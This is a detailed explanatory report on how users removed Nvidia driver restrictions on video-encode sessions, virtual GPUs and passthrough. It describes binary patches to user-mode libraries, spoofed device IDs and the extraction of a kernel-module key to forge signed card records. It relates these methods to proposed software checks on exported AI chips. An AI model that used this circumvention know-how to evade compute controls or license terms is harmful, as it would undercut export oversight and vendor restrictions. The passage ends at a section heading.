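# How users removed Nvidia's driver limits on encoding, virtual GPUs and passthrough, and what that predicts for checks on AI chips

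## What does Nvidia's driver restrict, and where do the checks run?

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. It sells them on GeForce cards for gamers and home computers, professional cards for workstations (Quadro, later RTX), and data-center cards for servers (Tesla, a name it has since dropped). Every card needs a driver, the software that lets an operating system use it. Nvidia has used the driver to withhold features from cheaper cards whose chips could support them. Users have removed three of these limits: a cap on how many videos a consumer card may encode at once, a block on sharing one card among several virtual machines, and a block on using the driver inside a virtual machine. This history is now relevant to export policy. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for exported advanced AI chips,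 and some ways of checking where a chip is, or whether its buyer holds a license, would run in the same kind of software.

### Shared chips, separate products

Designing a new chip is expensive, so Nvidia uses each design in many products. The GA102 chip, for example, is used in the GeForce RTX 3090 for gaming, the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40 for servers. Nvidia's documentation lists the A6000 and the A40, but no GeForce cards, as supporting vGPU, its licensed technology for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines.

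The circuitry in consumer cards can do more than Nvidia's driver allows. When enthusiasts got vGPU working on GeForce cards, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* described the feature as "supported by the silicon but locked out by software". Nvidia itself showed this for video encoding. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* reports that the company quietly raised the number of simultaneous encodes allowed on consumer cards, including ones people already owned.

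Software explains only part of the price gap between the product lines. In The Register's *Nvidia* (2018), a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti costs $699 and a Tesla V100 over $9,000, but the V100 is a different chip. It manages about 7 trillion double-precision operations a second (64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific work needs), against 0.355 trillion for the GeForce. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018), floating-point performance had been the biggest distinction between the product lines for years. A driver change can't add arithmetic units that a chip lacks. According to Tom's Hardware, one reason to charge more for vGPU is that companies expect it to work with their professional applications, and testing it with the makers of those applications costs money. The three limits are the cases where a cheaper card had the necessary hardware and the driver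 blocked its use.

### The path of one request

Nvidia's cards have a dedicated video encoder, NVENC, separate from the cores that draw the picture. A streaming program that needs to compress video of a game reaches the encoder through a user-mode library, a part of the driver that runs inside ordinary programs. The program loads this library and calls it to open an encode session. On Linux, the library is an ordinary file in a system directory, as an older Nvidia driver manual shows. Nvidia ships it in compiled form without source code, so altering it takes some skill in working out what the machine code does and making a binary patch, a change to the compiled file itself. But the file is on the owner's disk, and the card never inspects it.

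The library passes the request to the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges. The module sets up access to the card and keeps programs out of each other's memory. The owner decides what runs here too. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds the module on the owner's machine and rebuilds it for each new kernel version. Much of the module was once a closed binary. With driver R515 in 2022, Nvidia began to publish source code for an open version, which is the only one it supports on the Blackwell generation and later. The user-mode parts remain closed and are identical with either module.

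Operating systems often check a digital signature before loading a kernel module. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Finally Embraces Open Source with GPU Kernel Modules*, the open release should make signing and distribution easier for companies such as Canonical and SUSE. These signatures protect a machine's owner from tampering by others, but they give Nvidia little protection from the owner, who can turn the check off or, on Linux, enroll their own key. Anyone with administrator rights therefore controls both the user-mode library and the kernel module, and can remove a limit that is enforced only there.

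The kernel module passes the request to the card. Cards since the Turing generation of 2018 contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), and Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP can take over setup and management work that the driver traditionally did on the computer's main processor. The GSP's firmware, the software that runs on processors inside the card, comes as files with the driver. An owner can edit these files as easily as any others, but the card will refuse to run the edited versions.

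The refusal works because the verifier is in the hardware. Nvidia's chips contain small controllers called Falcons, and the hardware verifies the signature on their most trusted class of code at boot, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. Hopper and Blackwell chips have a dedicated security processor for this. It starts from read-only memory as soon as the card has power, before the driver loads and independently of the main processor, according to the kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The driver then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and a signature. The security processor authenticates and starts that piece, which then authenticates and launches the GSP firmware. Changing even one byte of the file requires a new valid signature, which only Nvidia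 can make.

A signature shows who issued a piece of code and that nobody has changed it since. Signed firmware can still contain bugs, and unless the card also tracks versions, it will accept an older signed release as well as a new one. Most importantly, the signature doesn't cover the data the code receives. If firmware relies on the kernel module to report how many encodes are running, an edited module can report a smaller number, and genuine firmware will then allow too many.

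Hopper and Blackwell cards store some settings in their own memory, including whether to operate in vGPU mode. According to the same Linux kernel documentation, the driver reads that setting early in the boot process to determine how the card should run. Where a setting is stored is therefore weak evidence of where the checks run, since at least part of the code that acts on this one is on the host.

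The path ends at the chip, where the encoder compresses the frames before the result returns to the program. Owners cannot rewire the chip, so a feature that Nvidia left out or permanently disabled during manufacture stays off whatever the driver does.

### One card, two guests

Two of the three limits concern virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. They add another layer of software between the driver and the card. Suppose the owner of a Linux computer with one Nvidia card wants to run two copies of Windows on that computer. The Linux system on the physical machine is the host, and each copy of Windows is a guest running in its own virtual machine. The software that creates and runs the virtual machines is the hypervisor. The one built into Linux is KVM.

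With passthrough, the owner gives one Windows guest the whole card. Nvidia's driver runs inside that guest, and the other guest can't use the card. With vGPU, both guests use the card at the same time. A program on the host, which Nvidia calls the Virtual GPU Manager, divides the card between them. Each guest runs an Nvidia graphics driver, and its share of the card appears to that driver as a separate GPU.

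These arrangements differ in where a check runs and what information it can use. Under passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, and nearly everything a guest can learn about its computer comes from the hypervisor, which the host's operator controls. With vGPU, Nvidia's code runs in both the host and the guest. The host's part checks whether the card may be divided, and the guest's part checks whether the virtual machine has a license. On a home machine, one person administers both host and guest. On a rented cloud machine, the tenant may have full rights inside the guest and none on the host, and so can patch the guest's driver but not the Virtual GPU Manager on the host.

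### Counting, identity and environment

A driver-enforced check is a restriction in which driver code on the owner's machine determines whether a use is allowed. The checks behind the three limits rely on different facts.

Nvidia's driver limits how many encoding sessions some cards can run at once. Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note* divides cards into "qualified" and "non-qualified". On a qualified card, only the capacity of the encoder, memory and other resources limits the number of sessions. All the non-qualified cards in a computer share one allowance, currently 12 sessions. In Nvidia's example, a computer has one Quadro RTX 4000 and three GeForce cards. The Quadro can run as many sessions as its resources allow, while the GeForce cards can run 12 in total, not 12 each. The shared allowance suggests that software on the host counts the sessions, since a card has no obvious way to detect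 how many sessions the other cards are running.

The driver decides whether a card supports vGPU by checking the PCI device ID the card reports, a number that identifies its model. Tom's Hardware reported that the unlocking tool substituted the ID of a supported card with the same features. The encoding limit also depends on the card's identity, because the driver has to determine whether a card is qualified before deciding whether to count its encoding sessions.

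To enforce the passthrough block, the GeForce driver for Windows checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine and did not start the card if it found any.

An owner can attack any of these checks by giving the driver false information or by editing the code that does the checking. Identity and environment checks are vulnerable to false information because the device ID and signs of a hypervisor reach the driver through software that the host's owner controls. A count is harder to fake from outside because the driver keeps it, so it is easier to edit the code that compares the count with the limit.

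### What the license forbids

Nvidia also restricts the same uses by contract. Under its current driver license, dated February 25, 2025, users may not "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" the compiled parts of the software, modify those parts, or "bypass, disable, or circumvent any technical limitation" in the software. GeForce and Titan software (Titan was a line of high-end consumer cards) "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". A user who breaks any of these terms loses the license automatically and must destroy every copy of the driver.

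Nvidia added these clauses at different times. An older license for GeForce software already banned modification and reverse engineering but had no separate ban on circumventing technical limits. Nvidia had added that ban by its 2023 driver license. The data-center clause dates from late 2017, though accounts disagree on the day. The Register found a cached copy of the license from December 31, 2017 that lacked the clause. Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* dates the change to November 30, citing the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet. Lambda is probably right, because Sakura's own notice discusses the clause and is dated December 21. TechPowerUp published a machine translation of the notice, which came as Sakura was suspending new orders for a line of GPU servers. The clause originally had an exception for blockchain processing, but the 2025 text has none.

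Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards to run around the clock in crowded server racks. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reported that many observers saw the ban as a way to make customers pay for the similar but more expensive Tesla line. Both explanations can be true. The license did not define "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition, a spokesperson acknowledged that there are many types and pointed to large deployments in multi-server racks that serve many users. The company also said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research use below data-center scale, but the clause contains no such exception. Nvidia did not describe any technical check behind the rule. It said it would approach users when it learned of an unlicensed use, which is much more likely to happen with a public hosting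 company than with a private server room.

Nvidia's license lets users modify anything Nvidia delivers as source code, but its ban on circumvention covers the software as a whole. Under the license, open-source components also carry their own license terms. The text doesn't make clear how these provisions would apply to someone who edited a limit out of the open kernel module.

Nvidia publishes a list of which vGPU terms its software enforces. The licensing guide for release 20 marks all the main types of virtual GPU as enforced by software, along with passthrough for professional 3D graphics. It marks passthrough for ordinary PC applications as "EULA only", meaning that only the end-user license agreement restricts it. Some products are restricted in both ways. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, written for release 16, requires one license per simultaneous user for the type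 of virtual GPU that streams applications, but the software checks for a license for only one of those users, and the rest are covered only by the contract.

Where the software enforces a license, the virtual machine starts at full capability and requests a license over the network from a license server, which the customer can host. According to the release 16 guide, without a license the frame rate drops to 15 per second after 20 minutes and to 3 after 24 hours, when CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computation on GPUs, also stops working. These times are counted from when the virtual machine has booted and its graphics driver has loaded, so driver code appears to make the decision to restrict the machine here too, even though the license comes from another machine. Where only the contract requires a license, nothing contacts a server, and Nvidia's status tool reports the product as licensed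 whether or not anyone has paid.

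## How did users remove the limit on simultaneous video encodes?

People often need several video encodes at once. Someone streaming a game may also want to save a higher-quality copy to disk. A home media server, such as one running Plex, re-encodes films for phones and televisions that can't play the original file, and a household may use several such devices at once. Each encode opens its own session on NVENC, the graphics card's video encoder, and on GeForce cards Nvidia's driver limits how many sessions can be open at the same time.

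The refusal could be confusing. In *nvenc error*, MUSH_PL asked for help on the forum of OBS, a free streaming and recording program, because it would no longer start a stream after updates to both OBS and the Nvidia driver. The error message gave too many concurrent sessions as the reason and included advice to close other recorders, such as Nvidia's ShadowPlay or the one built into Windows. MUSH_PL wasn't knowingly running any. Such recorders can run in the background, so an owner could reach a cap of two or three sessions without noticing.

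Nvidia's application note gives the example of a computer with one Quadro RTX 4000 and three GeForce cards, which can run a total of N + 12 sessions. N is the number that the Quadro's encoder and memory can handle, and 12 is the limit that the GeForce cards share. That limit would still be 12 with one GeForce card or four, although a fourth card would add encoding hardware. The March 2024 edition gave the total as N + 8 (Nvidia, 2024).

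The official way around the cap was to buy a different card. In *How to Increase number of NVENC concurrent sessions*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum asked whether adding GPUs or changing the program's calls would allow more than three sessions on one computer. The reply was to look for a suitable GPU in the support matrix, Nvidia's public list of what each card can encode. Techgage, a hardware news site, called uncapped encoding one of the lesser-known perks of Nvidia's professional Quadro cards. But according to Sims, in *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams*, some professional cards had a limit of three sessions and kept it when Nvidia raised the GeForce limit in 2023.

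### The cap compared with the hardware

Nvidia publishes encoding speeds next to the rule, so anyone can check how much of the encoder the cap left idle. On a GeForce RTX 3090, one encoder processes about 617 frames of 1080p video a second. That is for H.264, the most common video format, at a fairly fast preset (P3, on a scale from P1 to P7) with high-quality tuning and a variable bitrate. A stream at 30 frames a second needs 30 of those frames each second:

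617 ÷ 30 ≈ 20.6

The encoder could therefore handle about 20 such streams. The table compares this with each cap Nvidia has set.

| Cap | In force from | Frames per second when the cap is reached | Share of one RTX 3090 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | before June 2020 | 60 | 10% |
| 3 | June 2020 | 90 | 15% |
| 5 | March 2023 | 150 | 24% |
| 8 | January 2024 | 240 | 39% |
| 12 | December 2025 | 360 | 58% |

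The calculation assumes that every stream is ordinary 8-bit 1080p video, that the card runs at its highest video clock, and that memory and the rest of the computer keep up. It also assumes that splitting the work among many sessions doesn't slow it down, which is nearly true, since Nvidia describes the slowdown from switching between sessions as negligible.

The choice of settings matters more than any of this. At the slowest preset, P7, the same encoder processes 213 frames a second, or about seven streams, so a cap of 12 makes no difference. At P1 it processes 846, or 28 streams. Video at 60 frames a second halves the number of streams. A 4K picture has four times as many pixels as a 1080p one, so a rough estimate for 4K at P3 is five streams. The current cap still restricts users who run many light streams, but those running a few demanding ones will reach the limits of the hardware first.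 Even at the slowest preset, the RTX 3090 could encode more streams at 30 frames a second than the caps of two, three and five allowed.

Older and cheaper cards could also handle far more streams than the cap allowed. Nvidia's 2024 figures give 396 frames a second at P3 for the GTX 1060, a mid-range card from the years when the cap was two. That is enough for 13 streams. According to Tom's Hardware, the newer RTX 4090 has two active encoders, and its chip has a third that is active on the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card. Two encoders at 647 frames a second each could handle about 43 streams. Lifting the session cap doesn't activate the third encoder, so part of the difference between the two cards remains.

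One user's report fits the estimate. In *Fix for Driver Signing on Windows 11 24H2*, a late-2024 thread on TechPowerUp's forum, the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti wrote that a patched card could convert 23 streams from 1080p to a lower resolution, or 11 from 4K. The 3080 Ti uses the same chip design as the 3090. The post doesn't give the encoding settings, so the close match with the estimate of 20 may be partly luck.

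### Finding where the driver refuses

Some owners first got past the cap by making the card appear to be a different model. In February 2016, a user of the video conversion program FFmpeg described such a card in *Nvenc transcode on GTX690 with >1 channel per GPU*. The user called their GTX 690, which has two graphics chips, "unlocked" and equivalent to two Tesla K10s, but the computer's device list showed one chip as a K10 and the other still as a GTX 690.

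A project called nvidia-patch became the standard way to remove the limit. Its main copy is under the account keylase on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It modifies the binary of the driver's user-mode library and doesn't change the card. Code in the driver's user-mode layer decides whether a program may open an encoding session, and the patch changes the outcome of that decision so that the library always goes ahead. The card then receives an ordinary request to encode video and carries it out.

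Users didn't always understand this. In *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC*, Veeramachaneni (2018) asked FFmpeg's mailing list in July why a Quadro P4000 already running about 30 streams would not accept more. Dennis Mungai replied that the encoder had hard-coded limits "set in firmware" to make heavy users buy Tesla cards, and in the same message recommended keylase's patch. These statements conflict, because the patch edits a file on the computer's disk and doesn't change the firmware. Mungai also wrongly thought the P4000 was limited to about two sessions, although this one was already running about 30.

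Another member of the list, Yang Zhang, gave Veeramachaneni a better explanation. Zhang said the error code meant the card was out of memory, even though Nvidia's status tool could show a gigabyte free when this happened. The Quadro had reached a real resource limit. Zhang had also made FFmpeg use a patched copy of the library and run 60 standard-definition channels on a GeForce GTX 1070 Ti, at a time when the official limit for GeForce cards was two. Zhang could not add more because of insufficient memory. The patched library would not have helped if the card's firmware had enforced the official limit.

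Containers give cleaner evidence. A container gives a program its own set of files but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. When a container uses an Nvidia card, Nvidia's container software makes the host's user-mode driver libraries visible inside it as read-only files, while the kernel module stays on the host. According to *NVENC and NvFBC patches for Nvidia drivers*, the project's instructions as archived in late 2023, the patch works in a container even if the host is unpatched. As the container starts, a script makes the program use an altered copy of the library instead of the read-only one. The instructions in *nvidia-patch*, a 2020 copy of the project, describe the same arrangement.

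If two containers run on that host, one with the altered library and one without, they share the same card, firmware and kernel module. Only the first can exceed the cap, so the library must enforce it. A user therefore needs control over only the files in one container, not the host's driver.

The library can't enforce the cap alone, because the cap applies to the whole computer, while each program loads its own copy of the library and that copy can't directly detect sessions in other programs. An early Windows version of the patch hints at the rest of the mechanism. According to *Nvidia drivers patch for Windows*, the project's 2019 instructions, the patch lifted the cap only for 64-bit programs that reached the encoder through CUDA. But once such a program had opened ten sessions, every other program could also use ten, including 32-bit programs that the patch didn't cover. The higher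 limit lasted until the computer restarted.

Some part of the driver that all programs share must have stored the higher number. This was most likely the kernel module, although the instructions don't identify it. If so, Nvidia kept the limit in the more privileged layer, where users couldn't easily change it, but let the library set its value. This didn't protect the limit, because users could edit the library.

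### The companion patch for screen capture

The same project also removes a restriction on NvFBC (Nvidia Frame Buffer Capture), which lets a program copy the finished screen image directly from the card. This is useful for recording and for playing games remotely. Nvidia doesn't let other companies' programs use it on consumer cards. Those cards can use NvFBC, since Nvidia's own ShadowPlay recorder has used it on GeForce cards.

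The driver allows or blocks screen capture according to the type of card, without counting sessions. On Linux, a separate script patches the screen capture library, much as the first patch alters the encoding library. On Windows, the project offers a "wrapper", a substitute library that sits between the program and Nvidia's own library, according to *NVENC and NvFBC patches for Windows Nvidia drivers*. The capture patch arrived later than the encoding patch. In the archived Linux table, it starts with driver 440.26, while the encoding patch goes back to 375.39.

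### Keeping the patch working

Installing a new driver replaces the patched library, as one reader pointed out in the comments at Tom's Hardware, so the owner has to patch it again. The old patch usually doesn't work on the new library, because recompiling can move or alter the relevant code. The project therefore keeps a table of supported driver versions. By late 2023 the Linux table had more than 160 entries, and only one of them, 455.50.03, lacked an encoding patch. The table shows no sign of a redesign that stopped the patch for long. Updating the patch seems to have mostly meant finding the same check again in each new build.

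illnyang, in *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher*, tried to automate this. The tool, nvlax, analyzes the library's machine instructions and looks for code that has the structure of the check, instead of relying on a stored change for each version. illnyang tested it on three Linux drivers from two release series (470.74, 495.29.05 and 495.44) and expected it to work on earlier ones. On Windows it could handle the encoding library but not screen capture. One set of rules worked for all three drivers, which suggests that the check had changed little between them. Three versions is a small sample, though, and they were close together in time. illnyang credited keylase's project with the reverse engineering that made the tool possible.

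Windows needed more work, partly because it keeps separate libraries for 64-bit and 32-bit programs. The 2019 patch left 32-bit programs capped, except when a 64-bit program had already raised the limit. By April 2024 the project was publishing two patches for each Windows driver, one for each library. In late 2024 a contributor proposed another patch for programs that reach the encoder through Vulkan, a graphics interface that many companies support. Nvidia's driver evidently applied the limit in more than one place, so a user who removed it from one place might still be limited by another.

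Patching also broke the library's digital signature. This didn't affect most programs, but software built on Nvidia's streaming features, such as Moonlight, which sends games from a PC to another device, could reject the altered file. The Windows instructions worked around this by changing the system's settings. The signature check detected the tampering, but it ran on the same computer as the patched library, and the owner could switch it off.

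Some users reported worse problems. In *nvenc crash crashes obs*, an OBS user reported that NVENC sometimes crashed with the patch installed, and that OBS crashed too. The user accepted that OBS couldn't fix this and asked only for an error message warning that the library might have been altered. Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, a listing from early 2025, includes reports of failed patches on Windows and of a kernel panic (a crash of the whole operating system) after someone ran 16 copies of FFmpeg. One owner of an RTX 3060 got only nine sessions, and another user found that screen capture didn't work on driver 565.77. These are mostly titles of complaints, without a diagnosis, so some of the faults may have nothing to do with the patch.

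The Ecosyste.ms listing suggests that after users asked for support, it took about eight days for someone to submit a patch for driver 550.142 and about six for 550.127.08. A contributor called jailuthra submitted both. Nearly all of the recent driver updates on the list came from two people, jailuthra for Linux and ramhaidar for Windows. Sims had warned in 2023 that nobody could tell how long volunteers would continue this work. In early 2025 jailuthra opened a request titled "New maintainer needed".

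### How many people used it?

The patch existed by July 2018, when Mungai was recommending it by name, although Sims dated it to 2021. It may be older still. Ecosyste.ms' *Snawoot/nvidia-patch* gives July 2016 as the creation date of a related copy, but that repository may not have held a working patch from the start.

The patch drew a lot of attention on GitHub for a tool with one narrow purpose. An undated snapshot in awesome.facts.dev's *nvidia-patch* shows about 4,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and 278 forks, which are users' own copies of the project. The same page lists 3,253 stars for NCCL, Nvidia's own library for moving data between GPUs.

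The patch also spread beyond GitHub. On FFmpeg's bug tracker in March 2023, nyanmisaka answered a report about the session limit by pointing to the patch. The project's instructions link to guides for Plex and for Unraid, an operating system for home servers. TechPowerUp built the patch into NVCleanstall, its program for customizing Nvidia driver installations, and later removed the "experimental" label from the option, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*. NVCleanstall users could apply the patch by ticking a box, without visiting the project.

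This evidence doesn't show how many people used the patch. A star may come from someone who never installed it, one fork may supply a hundred servers, and neither count captures NVCleanstall users. The figures also don't show how many people would otherwise have bought a Quadro, which is what mattered to Nvidia's revenue. The evidence supports only the claim that the patch was easy to find and that people who ran media servers knew about it.

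### Why did Nvidia raise the cap?

Nvidia has raised the limit four times, at least three of them without an announcement. In June 2020, users noticed that Nvidia's support matrix had changed from two sessions to three, as btarunr reported in *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3*. An archived copy from two weeks earlier still showed two. The second increase, to five, came in the week after March 18, 2023, and Sims thought driver 531.41 had probably introduced it. Users of the media server Emby date the third increase, to eight, to January 2024, and Nvidia's document listed the new number by March.

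The latest increase, to 12, came with driver 591.44 in December 2025. Kayo33 (2025), in *Number of NVENC sessions*, noticed the new figure on Nvidia's website on December 17. The makers of vMix, a live video production program, found no mention of the increase in the release notes, so they tested it on an RTX 5070. Their *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* reports that all 12 encodes worked.

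The 2023 and 2024 increases in the limit applied to cards as old as the Maxwell generation of 2014. There were exceptions, such as the GTX 1630, which a user in the 2024 thread on TechPowerUp's forum noted still had a limit of three.

Many users thought their patches had pushed Nvidia to raise the limit. In the Emby discussion *nvidia geforce gpus now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions* (arche, 2024), one person guessed that Nvidia had seen everyone patching their cards and decided to do it for them. Another wrote that Nvidia had realized it couldn't beat the driver hackers when only software enforced the limit. Neither offered evidence from Nvidia.

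The timing doesn't support them much. The patch was available by July 2018, but Nvidia waited almost two years to add one session and nearly three more to add another two. An owner whose media server could handle ten streams had almost as much reason to patch at three as at two. If Nvidia had concluded that the limit was pointless, removing it would have made more sense than raising it in small steps. And because the patch was available throughout, it can't explain why Nvidia acted when it did.

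Demand from streamers explains the 2024 rise better. On January 8 of that year, the streaming site Twitch announced a feature it had developed with Nvidia and OBS. Twitch normally converts a broadcast into several resolutions on its own servers so that viewers with slow connections can watch. This was expensive, and Twitch couldn't guarantee it for every streamer. Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, explained in *Introducing the Enhanced Broadcasting Beta* (2024) that the streamer's own graphics card would now produce the different versions. Delgado wrote in *Twitch, OBS and NVIDIA to Release Multi-Encode Livestreaming* that the feature would start with up to three resolutions at once, and that testers could try up to five streams in the following months.

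The first version fitted within the existing cap of five sessions. The planned version would have used all five, and a streamer who also recorded the game locally would have needed a sixth. Nvidia was promoting GeForce cards for this purpose, so the cap would soon have restricted its own product. The rise to eight in the same month left room for five streams and some recording. Nvidia never confirmed the connection, but this is the best-supported explanation for any of the rises.

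A smaller version of the same problem may have led Nvidia to raise the cap in 2023. A Tom's Hardware reader observed that Windows' recording features often occupy one session and that OBS needs two to stream and record at the same time, which uses up a cap of three.

Competition is also a plausible explanation. In 2022 Intel and AMD both released cards that could encode AV1, a newer and more efficient video format. Another Tom's Hardware reader argued that Intel's cards were cheaper, produced nearly the same quality and had no artificial session limit. When some people suspected in 2020 that Nvidia was worried about AMD's next cards, a poster on TechPowerUp's forum replied that AMD's encoder was far too poor to worry anyone. Competition is therefore a more plausible explanation for 2023 than for 2020. The rise to 12 has no obvious trigger of either kind.

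Patching may still have made it easier for Nvidia to raise the cap. The hobbyists who most wanted extra sessions could already get them for free, so Nvidia had fewer Quadro sales to lose. Businesses that obeyed the driver license, which bans modifying the software, remained subject to the cap, and that may be one reason Nvidia raised it without removing it. Only sales figures or internal documents could show how much patching influenced Nvidia, and it has published neither.

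The higher caps reduced demand for the patch. The user arche had been patching for years before discovering that eight sessions were now available without the patch. Another Emby user, who had also patched often, expected to run out of network bandwidth or televisions before reaching eight sessions. The RTX 3080 Ti owner with 23 streams was still applying the patch in late 2024, but "out of habit more than anything".

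## How did users enable virtual GPUs on consumer cards?

GeForce owners could always encode a few videos at once, but Nvidia's software gave them no access to vGPU, the technology for sharing one card among several virtual machines. Nvidia sells vGPU mainly to organizations that keep their employees' desktops on servers. For example, an architect with a light laptop connects to a virtual machine in the company's data center, where a graphics card draws the building model and the server sends back the picture. Administrators like this because they can easily move virtual machines between servers and set up new ones for new employees, as Shah explains in *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* (2021), a manual that users of the unlocking tool wrote.

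Sharing also spreads the cost of the card. Each virtual GPU keeps a fixed part of the card's memory until an administrator removes that virtual GPU, according to *vfio/nvidia-vgpu*, a draft chapter for the Linux kernel's documentation by Nvidia engineer Wang (2025). A card with 48 GB can therefore serve 12 employees with 4 GB each.

Customers pay Nvidia for the card and again for software licenses. Nvidia's licensing guide describes three products: vApps for streamed office programs, vPC for whole Windows desktops, and vWS for professional graphics applications. Shah notes that the GRID K1 and K2, early vGPU cards, needed no licenses. The models that Nvidia now recommends in *GPUs for Virtualization* are all server cards, including the L4, the A16 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition.

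Hobbyists wanted the same thing on a smaller scale. Shah's examples are a virtual machine on which friends can play games, and a copy of Windows with full graphics on a Linux computer. Notebookcheck thought one Linux system could host several Windows machines for gaming and content creation. But in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a respondent named Simon did not expect vGPU ever to reach consumer cards. Simon wrote that it needs software on both host and guest, as well as features that take effort to develop and maintain.

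### How the software checked the model

In early 2021 Jonathan Johansson released a tool that made vGPU run on some GeForce cards. Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* names him as the project's creator, and the project's documentation, *vgpu_unlock*, describes in unusual detail the checks the tool had to pass.

Nvidia's vGPU software for the host includes two background programs. The first starts with the computer and gets each installed Nvidia card's PCI device ID, the number that identifies its model, from the kernel module. It then compares that number with the models that support vGPU. If it finds a match, Linux lists the card as one that an administrator can divide into virtual GPUs. The second program requests the same information when a virtual machine with a virtual GPU starts.

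Johansson's tool intercepted the kernel module's replies to both programs and replaced the consumer card's ID with that of a supported professional card. The programs then worked as Nvidia had designed them to, but used the false ID.

Nvidia had anticipated this to some extent and had the kernel module make a second, much more elaborate check. The module read two numbers from the card. It used the first to look up a record in two tables, one for cards that support vGPU and one for all the others. The record was encrypted and carried a keyed checksum, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute. The module used the second number as the key, both to check that nobody had altered the record and to decrypt it. The decrypted record contained the device ID again. If the ID did not belong to a supported model, or if any earlier step failed, the module did not create the virtual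 GPU.

This check is stronger than the first because it ties the card's identity to a secret in the card, so a false ID in a message between two programs can't defeat it. Its weakness is that the same key both makes and verifies the checksum. The module had to read the key to check the record, and it did so on the owner's computer, where other code could read it too. Johansson's patch added code to the kernel module that copied the key, changed the device ID in the card's record, computed a new valid checksum, and put the new record in the table of supported cards.

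If Nvidia had signed these records as it signs its firmware, nobody outside the company could have forged one. But owners could still have bypassed the check by editing the code that acts on the result, as users did with the encoding library. The cryptography made the work harder but didn't change who could do it. According to Johansson's documentation, the module first performed operations on the card whose purpose the developers did not know. They didn't need to know, because they let the module carry out those operations and changed only what came afterwards.

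### Why the tool needed a professional twin

According to the original documentation, the tool works only if Nvidia sells a Tesla card that supports vGPU and uses the same physical chip as the GeForce card. Once the ID has changed, the driver sets up the GeForce card as if it were the professional one. Those settings suit the hardware because both cards have the same chip, so the code that Nvidia wrote for its business customers runs. If no professional model has that chip, there is no suitable ID for the tool to use. A false ID can only make the driver use circuits that the card already has.

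Many later users followed PolloLoco's setup guide, *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*. (Proxmox VE is a system for running virtual machines, popular on home servers.) PolloLoco tested the guide on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which has 11 GB of memory. The tool presents this card as a Quadro RTX 6000, a professional card with the same chip but more memory. The guide's sample output therefore shows the Quadro's capacity of 24 virtual GPUs with 1 GB each, but the 2080 Ti has memory for fewer than half of them.

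A newer version of the documentation, also called *vgpu_unlock*, loosens the rule and requires only a card of the same generation as a supported professional one. It still recommends the same chip and warns that low-end models may not run smoothly. PolloLoco goes further and lists as usable every Pascal and Turing card and most second-generation Maxwell cards, but not the GTX 970.

Even when the tool worked, it was less polished than Nvidia's own product. Programs that drew with OpenGL, a graphics interface common in professional software, were unstable on some types of virtual GPU. Nvidia had designed the host software for cards without a screen, so users with only one card lost the picture on their own monitor. Users solved this by merging the vGPU software with the ordinary GeForce driver, though Shah was not sure that the host could still use CUDA afterwards. Shah also told readers not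 to use the tool in production. Companies that wanted dependable virtual desktops therefore had practical as well as legal reasons to keep buying supported cards.

### Rewrites and new drivers

Other people soon took over much of the work. mbilker's *vgpu_unlock-rs* rewrote the part that deals with the two background programs in the Rust programming language, and removed the need for Python and a separate interception tool. It still relied on Johansson's changes to the kernel module. Nvidia sells virtual GPU types that differ in maximum resolution, frame rate, memory and access to CUDA, and the rewrite also lets the host's owner override each of these for each virtual GPU. Some of the differences between Nvidia's virtual products were therefore also settings in host software.

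PolloLoco's guide combined the Rust version with binary patches for Nvidia's host driver. Each patch fits only one driver version, a problem the encoding patch's developers also had. One copy of the guide lists patches for 18 releases of the vGPU software, from 14.2 to 17.5, although a few share a driver. On September 13, 2025, PolloLoco merged a patch for release 19.0. More than four years after the original tool came out, the method still worked on the older cards with new Nvidia software.

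Nvidia made vGPU harder to use on the oldest unlocked cards, apparently without aiming at their owners, when release 17.0 ended support for Pascal and earlier generations. Professional models such as the Tesla P4 also lost support, so their owners now needed a patch to run new releases on cards that Nvidia had sold for vGPU use. PolloLoco advised them to stay on release 16, which Nvidia planned to support until July 2026. That date has passed, and Nvidia's documentation, updated in November 2026, covers release 20. Owners of an unlocked GTX 1080 therefore have to choose between an expired branch and extra patching.

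The cards themselves are also getting old. The newest GeForce generation on which the tool works is Turing, which dates from 2018.

| Generation | GeForce cards | Professional card with a shared chip | Does vGPU run on the GeForce cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell 2.0 | GTX 900 | Tesla M60 | Mostly, but not on the GTX 970 |
| Pascal | GTX 10 | Tesla P40 | Yes, with extra patches from release 17.0 |
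| Turing | GTX 16, RTX 20 | Quadro RTX 6000 | Yes |
| Ampere | RTX 30 | RTX A6000 | No |
| Ada | RTX 40 | RTX 6000 Ada | No |

The third column gives one example for each generation, and not every GeForce card in a row has that exact chip.

### The RTX 3090 crash

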